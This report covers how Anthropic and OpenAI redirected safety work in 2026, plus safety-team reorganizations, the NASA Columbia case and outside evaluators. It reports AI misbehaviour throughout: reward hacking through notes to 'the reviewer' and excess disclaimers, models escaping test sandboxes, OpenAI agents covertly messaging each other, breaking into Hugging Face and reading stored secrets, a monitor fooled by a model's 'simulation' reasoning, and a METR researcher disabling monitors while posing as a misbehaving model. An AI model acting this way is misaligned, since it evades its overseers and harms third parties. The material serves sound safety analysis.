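Anthropic noticed only late in Claude Sonnet 3.7's training that the model tended to reward hack, and it began building tools to catch this behavior. By 2026, an automated system reviewed every RL environment before and during a training run, but a person still had to judge each one it flagged.

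In February, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Because staff noticed within days, Anthropic had to discard only three days of training. It changed the environments and restarted from a copy of the model that had not yet learned these habits.

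By spring, flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could remove or fix them. Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, the notes a model writes while it works through a task. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A handful of configuration mistakes had caused it, and while searching for them, staff found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

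In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, while the people who had made the environments tested and fixed them. In the terms of the worked example, the company capped production and turned producers into reviewers. They already knew the tasks, so they presumably needed less instruction than outsiders would have. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

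During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so the share that taught models to cheat may be much smaller.

The rebuilt system still depends on people to judge the flags. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of them, so Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissal. Stricter criteria probably mean more work per flag, so the queue could return unless the monitors also raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic expects the people who build the environments to help reduce false alarms.

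Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have, to see what flawed environments can do. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model behaved much less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The 80 environments were a worst case because Anthropic picked them for their flaws. The experiment makes a month's freeze look worthwhile, but it can't show how much harm the flagged 10% would have done.

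### About 150 engineers move to security

Early in April, Anthropic's security team also began a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses. This effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, staff were running far more AI agents than the old access controls could handle, and new infrastructure was appearing too quickly for a security team of fixed size to keep up with.

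About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training or RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The teams reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic from the computing clusters by default and retired old infrastructure. Much of this was ordinary engineering, so product engineers could probably be useful fairly soon. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

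According to the theory section, oversight teams may lose time because they lack authority over other teams' staff. That doesn't seem to have delayed this effort, though Anthropic doesn't say who approved it or how long approval took. The company also doesn't say how many of the 150 went to reliability, which mostly means keeping products running and may not count as oversight.

Anthropic's own account and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* both date the engineers' move to April, before Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July. Some other press accounts make the move seem like a response to those incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports in the present tense that the company "is seconding" the engineers, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* mentions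 the move alongside the later pauses without dating it. The order matters because moving 150 people before a known incident shows more foresight than waiting for one.

### The evaluations that the April work missed

The exit criteria could cover only the weaknesses that Anthropic had thought of. The company had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those that ran in other companies' systems. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually only ran an automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

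OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In each case, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left the connection open. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions.

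Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some tests with internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident among them. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months, including during the security effort in April.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken one person about 77 working years, so Anthropic could not have done it by reassigning staff.

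Besides the outside cybersecurity tests, Anthropic paused its own tests of unreleased models briefly and the riskier RL environments for several weeks. During those weeks, it built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A second version monitors training, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review.

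The company also asked its testing partners to isolate their systems, watch every run live and confirm beforehand that each task has a solution. Models often look for a way around a task they can't complete as intended. Anthropic had spent April searching its training environments for impossible tasks, but apparently had not checked its evaluations for them.

When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behavior. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident from the July 30 report. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning misled the monitor.

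Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because of what the models had written about being in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A wrong diagnosis can misdirect effort, because an operational failure calls for better isolation, while a misaligned model also needs different training.

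### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems to look for the answers to ExploitGym, a test they were taking that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

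OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. Most involved an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. The agents had begun using it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
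| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4 to 6 | Agents overloaded the server, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Responders rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw behind the takeover |
| July 7 to 8 | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet within about a day | No response |
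| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| July 19 to 20 | A new alert led responders to evidence that linked the agents to the break-in | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Someone at OpenAI noticed something on each of the first three occasions. The staff who responded in early July rebuilt the server within about a day of the alert, but they treated the problem as a flaw in one server. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand that agents were cooperating. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

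Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies did not compare stolen passwords until July 20, when they realized that they might be investigating the same incident.

### OpenAI's pause and new monitoring

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 20. By July 23 it had shut down almost all work involving the family of research models responsible for most of the break-in, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model.

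In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. "Pacing" is the industry's word for slowing development so that safety work can keep up. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

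OpenAI has given several reasons for slowing down. One was the break-in. Another was that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, might be capable of cyberattacks at the level OpenAI's safety policy classes as "Critical". The policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi that a third reason was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

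A threshold set in advance should shorten the deciding stage. OpenAI reached its assessment of Astra on August 7 but doesn't say when the two-week pause began, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy triggered the pause or the break-in already had.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, uses tools in RL training or evaluations. Since August 7, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI reviewers. By October 29, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system covered all RL runs of the company's most capable models, with four automated layers and people responding to the alerts.

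OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. The company moved safety and alignment experiments to its new, more secure systems before other work, so the people running those experiments probably waited less than most capability researchers.

On August 18, OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on their RL training. The technical report, published eight days later, stresses internal coding rather than research. The report's description fits better with *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), which found that RL runs were unmonitored when the review began on July 21.

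OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alert reached staff on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue. The rule on what happens after an alert may therefore matter more than the extra coverage. The June responders knew the activity was real, so the new 30-minute rule would have expected them to stop the test if the system had ranked the alert high enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI is also writing down which behavior staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop work.

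### How long each stage took

The published dates leave many gaps. The Anthropic columns in the table come from the company's August 31 post, and the last column combines OpenAI's three accounts.

| Stage | Anthropic: RL environments | Anthropic: security | OpenAI: monitoring research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck moves | By spring, exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Noticing | Unknown | By early April | Staff saw signs around May 26; the company linked its agents to the break-in on July 20 |
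| Deciding | By April, exact date unknown | By early April, exact date unknown | Stopped the test on July 20; date of the decision to extend monitoring unknown |
| Moving resources | From April, in a freeze of about a month | From early April, end date unknown | Two-week training pause, start date unknown |
| Becoming competent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Taking effect | After the freeze, as repaired environments returned | By early summer, when most teams had met their exit criteria | New rule public by August 18; largest run restarted on August 28 |

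OpenAI took about 55 days to notice the problem, from the first signs in May to July 20, and another 29 to announce the new monitoring rule. Noticing therefore took about two-thirds of those 84 days, compared with a quarter of the lag at the invented company in the first section. The signs in May were fainter than the June 27 alert, so the count could reasonably start at the alert instead. Noticing would then take 23 of 52 days.

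Neither company says when its staff became competent at their new work. The theory and the experiments both suggest that this would take a long time for work that relies on judgment. These cases can't test that, because much of the new work was engineering or automated monitoring, and the companies don't say how long their staff took to get good at judging alerts.

### Quick to act, slow to notice

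These cases suggest that a large AI company can redirect work within weeks once its leaders decide to. Anthropic overhauled its training environments in about a month, and OpenAI had a new monitoring rule four weeks after it linked its agents to the break-in. The fastest steps all involved stopping something, since managers can halt a test or freeze changes in a day without training anyone. Building a safer replacement took longer, and OpenAI's largest run restarted 39 days after July 20.

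A less flattering reading is that companies shift effort only after a backlog or harm forces them to. Anthropic froze its environments when it could no longer vet them. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents broke into another company, and Anthropic closed the gap in its evaluations only after OpenAI's incident prompted it to check.

The April security effort is the best evidence against this reading. Anthropic moved the engineers because of how it expected AI agents to develop, and the January incident can't have prompted the move because nobody had found it yet. OpenAI also acted on smaller failures at least once. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI then used the failures to design new tests.

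The first reading mostly fits what happened after leaders decided to act, and the second mostly fits how long it took to get their attention. If so, a company would save more time by handling early warnings better than by transferring staff faster. If OpenAI had stopped the test on June 27, it could have gained about three weeks and might have prevented the break-in.

Two companies are too few to show how common either pattern is, and the sample is skewed because teams that moved to a new bottleneck in time had little reason to publish a timeline, while those that never noticed their bottleneck had no timeline to publish. Neither company has released similar dates for a shift within its capability teams, so the cases also can't show whether oversight teams shift more slowly than capability teams.

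The companies themselves wrote most of this record. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). The warnings from May, June and early July all came before those dates, so the independent review did not cover most of the delay in noticing. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own report for that earlier period, though it includes some embarrassing details, such as the June 27 decision to let the test run.

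Anthropic's public statements also need careful reading. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August the company maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, so that pause was probably under way, or had only just ended, when Axios published its article. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The investigation has a wider remit than OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face analysis, and it may show when people at Anthropic first saw signs of trouble.

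## How AI companies have organized and reorganized their safety teams

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI could redirect work in 2026 because every team answered to them. A head of safety has less power, and how much less depends on where the company puts its safety staff and what it lets them decide.

### Three designs

A company can put its safety staff in a separate unit, embed them in the research and product teams whose work they check, or embed most of them and keep a central group that writes the rules. The table describes a typical version of each design and its likely effect on the five stages of the reallocation lag. Nobody has measured these effects, so the last five rows are based on reasoning alone.

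| | Separate unit | Embedded staff | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | Head of safety | Research or product manager | Central group sets minimum checks, managers set the rest |
| Who controls computing power | Head of safety if the unit has its own budget, otherwise research leaders | Research or product manager | Managers, apart from a share for the central group |
| Who can stop a launch | Head of safety, if the chief executive or board allows it | The manager responsible for the launch | Central group |
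| Noticing | Slow, because news arrives through reports | Fast within a team, slow for problems that span teams | Fast if embedded staff pass on what they see |
| Deciding | Fast inside the unit, slow if other teams must help | Fast if the manager agrees | Fast where rules exist, otherwise two groups must agree |
| Moving resources | Slow between units | Fast within a team | Fast if the central group has people to lend |
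| Becoming competent | Plenty of safety experts to learn from, less knowledge of the product | Good knowledge of the product, few safety experts nearby | Central experts can teach embedded staff |
| Taking effect | Slow, because another team must make the change | Fast, because the same team makes it | Fast, except where the central group must approve |

An organization chart doesn't fully show how independent or powerful a safety team is. A separate unit that has to ask research leaders for all its computing resources depends on them about as much as embedded staff do. If embedded staff can halt a training run, they have more power than a separate unit that can only advise.

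### OpenAI's separate teams, 2023 to February 2026

OpenAI has the longest public record of reorganizing its safety teams. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to make AI systems safe even when they are much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Because this amount was fixed, the team's share would have fallen to 4% if OpenAI's total had grown fivefold. The team never got what it was promised, according to a Fortune investigation cited in Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

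The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research about ten months after creating it. Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Superalignment had its own leaders and research plan, but people outside the team controlled the chips it needed.

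OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, mainly to publish more freely and work independently. He wrote that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree.

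OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. In his farewell message, which Obsolete published in full, Brundage wrote that the economists would move to OpenAI's new chief economist, the other staff would join various teams, and some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building. Mission Alignment therefore inherited at least some of its work from AGI Readiness, although Gizmodo describes it as the apparent successor to Superalignment.

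OpenAI dissolved its seven-member Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up" and became the company's chief futurist, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave the other members new roles.

When a company's bottleneck changes, it should move the members of a team that has finished its project. Outsiders would need to know what the seven people did next to tell whether they moved to a more urgent safety problem or OpenAI just ended the work.

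### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Jain reported to Mia Glaese, who went from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

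The chief research officer, Mark Chen, presented the merger as a response to the demands of safety work. In a memo seen by WIRED, he told staff that these demands kept increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them after much shorter cycles.

After the merger, the safety staff kept their own head and were not spread among product teams, but their head now reported to someone who also had research duties. Glaese can settle disagreements between the safety and research staff who report to her, or move people between the groups, without asking anyone more senior. But she is responsible for both the test and the deadline when a safety test threatens to delay research.

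OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as replying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the newspaper did not withdraw its report.

Senior staff are now each responsible for a subject, which neither side disputes. OpenAI listed cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and said the leaders of all three report to Jain. Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job, but no single team now has a complete view.

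According to OpenAI, Jain has it. That may be enough if the subject leaders compare their findings, but some problems span several subjects. The Hugging Face break-in involved agents that were good at hacking, agents that ignored the limits of their task, and a badly protected server. An expert on hacking ability might have seen only the first.

The dates don't show whether the reorganization helped or hurt. News of the merger came out on July 10, the day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The reported change to Preparedness came shortly after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, and the new monitoring rule followed in August. All of this happened in six weeks, so nobody can separate the effects of the new reporting lines from those of the emergency.

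Under the new structure, OpenAI still shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the start of October after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A board committee can also delay a release, a power that OpenAI announced in September 2024. The committee sits outside the research organization, so the merger did not give research leaders sole control over launches.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

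Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company requires as its models become more capable. Under the October 2024 version, a central official called the Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and release decisions and made sure the policy had enough resources. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was too dangerous for the existing safeguards.

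In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, took over as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, who had held the post since 2023. Someone with both jobs hears about research problems early and can free up researchers to work on them, but also has to judge work in which they have a stake.

In August 2024, Google DeepMind described a single safety organization led by Anca Dragan. One of its teams worked on risks from future AI and tested models for dangerous capabilities, while another trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. A council of senior staff from across the company reviewed projects against its AI principles.

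Microsoft, which also trains its own models, has a central Office of Responsible AI that writes rules for people in the product divisions to apply. In 2023 the company counted nearly 350 people who worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. In 2024 it counted more than 400, over half of them full-time. The total grew by about 15%, while the number of full-time staff grew by more than 55%.

These headcounts can't be compared across companies. Microsoft's figure covers fairness and other subjects that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind gave only growth rates for its team on future risks, 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024, which together nearly doubled the team. Safety staff are also harder to count when a company embeds them in other teams, because an engineer who spends a third of the week on safety may be counted as one person, a third of a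 person or not at all.

### Embedding and redundancy

Embedded staff usually hear about problems sooner. At the invented company in the first section, managers learned about the growing queue from a monthly report, 28 days after the new agent arrived. A checker working alongside the engineers would have known about the agent on the first day. Embedded staff can often act faster too, because they don't need to persuade another team to fix a flaw.

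However, they may see only their own team's work. Their manager usually decides their pay and promotion, and a manager with a launch scheduled has a reason to want the check finished before it.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

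Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or airlines, with careful planning and several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He blames recent failures on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. If he is right, a company that tries to shift effort faster by letting everyone act quickly may make such failures more likely.

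Robinson's argument is more about redundancy than reporting lines, but reporting lines can undermine redundancy. Suppose one reviewer misses one serious flaw in ten, and a second reviewer, working independently, also misses one in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred. If both have the same manager, who makes them skip the review before one launch in five, those launches have no safeguard and the two reviewers miss about 21 flaws in a hundred overall.

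OpenAI replied through Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Outside testers come close to what Robinson asks for, because they don't report to anyone responsible for the launch. The reply, as Constantin reports it, does not address Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches.

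Giving a second person the power to halt a run can make the first response faster, because either of them can act. Having two people slows a company down when both have to agree before work can continue. A company could therefore let any one reviewer stop a run but require two to restart it.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA had to rethink the independence of its safety staff after the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers never obtained them.

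The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule also had power over technical requirements, and that safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money. In August 2003 it recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

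The accident offers support for both sides of the argument about embedding. The people closest to the work noticed the strike within a day, so a more distant safety unit would probably not have noticed it sooner. The failure came in deciding what to do about it, where independence should help most. OpenAI's June 27 alert was similar in one respect, because staff correctly traced the activity and then advised that the test could continue.

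NASA first tried a fairly centralized design, giving the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to engineers responsible for particular systems. In 2006 it settled on a mixture, moving much of this authority to the engineering directors of its field centers. Engineers could then work inside a project but take a disagreement to someone outside it.

That June, two independent officials, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come loose. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely in July. Their independence brought their objection to the head of the agency before the launch, though it did not give them a veto. In 2003, the engineers' requests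 had stalled at a lower level.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss. This is weak evidence that the authority worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights. At that rate, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights without a loss. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so it would be hard to credit the authority even with a longer record.

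AI companies release products much more often than NASA launched shuttles. Tech Brew counted more than 20 model updates at OpenAI in the year to February 2026. NASA took six years to fly about that many shuttle missions after it resumed flights. If OpenAI held a launch review like NASA's for every update, it would hold one about every two and a half weeks. That may leave enough time for a brief check of a small update, but not for a long investigation each time. An AI company could require independent approval only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as starting its largest training run, and leave smaller decisions to embedded staff.

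The power to decide what counts as an anomaly might be easier to copy. At an AI company, the people who want a training run to continue would then not be able to dismiss the monitor's warnings about it. But someone else would have to be available at all hours to assess them, because a warning about an agent can't wait for a meeting.

### Staff turnover

However a company organizes its safety teams, it needs people who know the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His estimate excluded people who worked on the safety of existing products. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams, where they could continue similar projects.

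OpenAI as a whole grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, AGI safety staff fell from roughly 4% of the company to 1%, and the 16 who remained had far more colleagues whose work might need checking.

Obsolete looked at four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage co-wrote, and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI still worked there in October 2024. That equals a loss of roughly a third of the group each year. The sample is small and may count some people twice, and almost any fast-growing technology company would lose many people in that time.

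More safety leaders left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Besides Heidecke, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. In early October OpenAI said it had parted with three more employees, whom the press described as safety researchers, for mishandling sensitive information. Achiam objected that the company should explain what kind of information justified this. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February without giving a specific reason.

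When people leave, for whatever reason, the team loses their skill. Suppose six of the twelve experienced checkers at the invented company had left before the new agent arrived. The remaining six would have had to teach 24 newcomers, four each instead of two, while checking half as many environments as before. Experienced staff also remember why a check exists and which alerts turned out to be serious, so losing them can slow noticing as well as training.

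Promoting from within reduces the damage from a departure. Jain had led safety teams at OpenAI before becoming interim head, and Heidecke had worked there since 2021. Some people who leave join another developer's safety team. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024. People who make such moves can still use what they know about alignment, but their knowledge of the old employer's code and monitoring is of little use at the new one.

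Capability teams lose people too. By February 2026, half the founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left, two in the same week. No company has published turnover rates for its safety and capability teams side by side, so turnover may slow both equally. But a safety team of seven has fewer people to cover for a departing colleague than a product team of seventy does.

Reorganizing can cause departures. A policy researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2021 left after the AGI Readiness team ended, telling colleagues that with Brundage and the team gone, it seemed possible to do more for AI safety outside the company. OpenAI had moved the team's staff to other teams, which at least on paper kept a job open for this kind of work, but it still lost someone with more than three years of experience there. A careful handover can save some of that knowledge. Before he left, Brundage worked with Achiam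 to transfer projects to the new team, and he offered to meet colleagues who wanted to talk.

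## Outside evaluators and governments

An AI company can give its safety staff a new model and more computing power on the day it decides to. An outside evaluator has to ask the company for access and find donors or clients to pay for the work. A government agency may also need a law before it can demand information, a budget before it can hire, and recruits who will accept less than AI companies pay. Outsiders can therefore lose months before their staff can start work.

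### How far public models trail internal ones

Outsiders are also slower to notice a change if they haven't seen the model that caused it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published charts of its models' progress since 2023, including models it had not released. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains the first measure in the charts, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). The second is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

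Three of the unreleased models date from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored much higher on the index than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

The index treats benchmarks like exam questions of different difficulty, so it can compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few of these benchmarks overlap with public ones, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the gap or compare it with the public index.

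The gap is also hard to express in months. By December, the August model had been unreleased for at least three months, but Anthropic may have preferred to release a later one. One estimate, cited in the theory section, is that public models trail internal ones by three to six months. A delay of the same length matters more when progress is fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's index scores, found that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Mythos Preview.

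Evaluators who first see a model shortly before its release miss the period when the company's own staff and agents use it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing should start during training because a misaligned model could already do harm then. OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face break-in during an internal test, which supports his argument.

### How long evaluators get

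In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to check new models. Testers had six months to check GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

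More than a year later, some testers told Axios that they were under similar time pressure, with far less time for testing than before and in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several testers often share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so even a well-staffed team may not be able to run a large test before the release date.

METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In its summary, METR (2026) calls the assessment preliminary and says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

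Evaluators can read a company's results much faster than they can repeat its tests, so a small team can cover far more in two weeks. But they may then miss what the company missed. The most useful requests may be those that make the company recheck its own work, as when Anthropic found its fourth security incident while preparing material for METR.

Outside reviews also take time to write. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 11 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published the review 29 days later, on March 12. Its review of the company's February argument about automated research came out on May 8, at least 69 days after the argument (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had deployed a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in Project Glasswing. Such a review can still improve the company's next argument, but it comes too late to affect most decisions about the model it covers.

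### Tests that wear out

An evaluator who gets enough time may still lack a good test. A benchmark can't show which models are more dangerous once most of them score around 95%, and companies may have trained their models on it. Cisco told Axios that it had built a new internal benchmark because existing ones could not measure its security models properly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks were also getting harder to measure.

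Replacing a worn-out test can be expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark using serious, undisclosed software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said the responsible way to do this was to buy information about them, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A benchmark using 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before any model was tested. EquiStamp would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

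A test can also become less reliable when a model recognizes it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones don't. Hiring more people to run the same test isn't enough to fix this.

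### What METR could do with deeper access

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally in February and March 2026, rather than testing one model just before release. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some private information about how they used them.

In the study, METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, company data and records of past incidents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments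 to become substantially more plausible within months.

Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. An evaluator with access only to the model could not have run this experiment.

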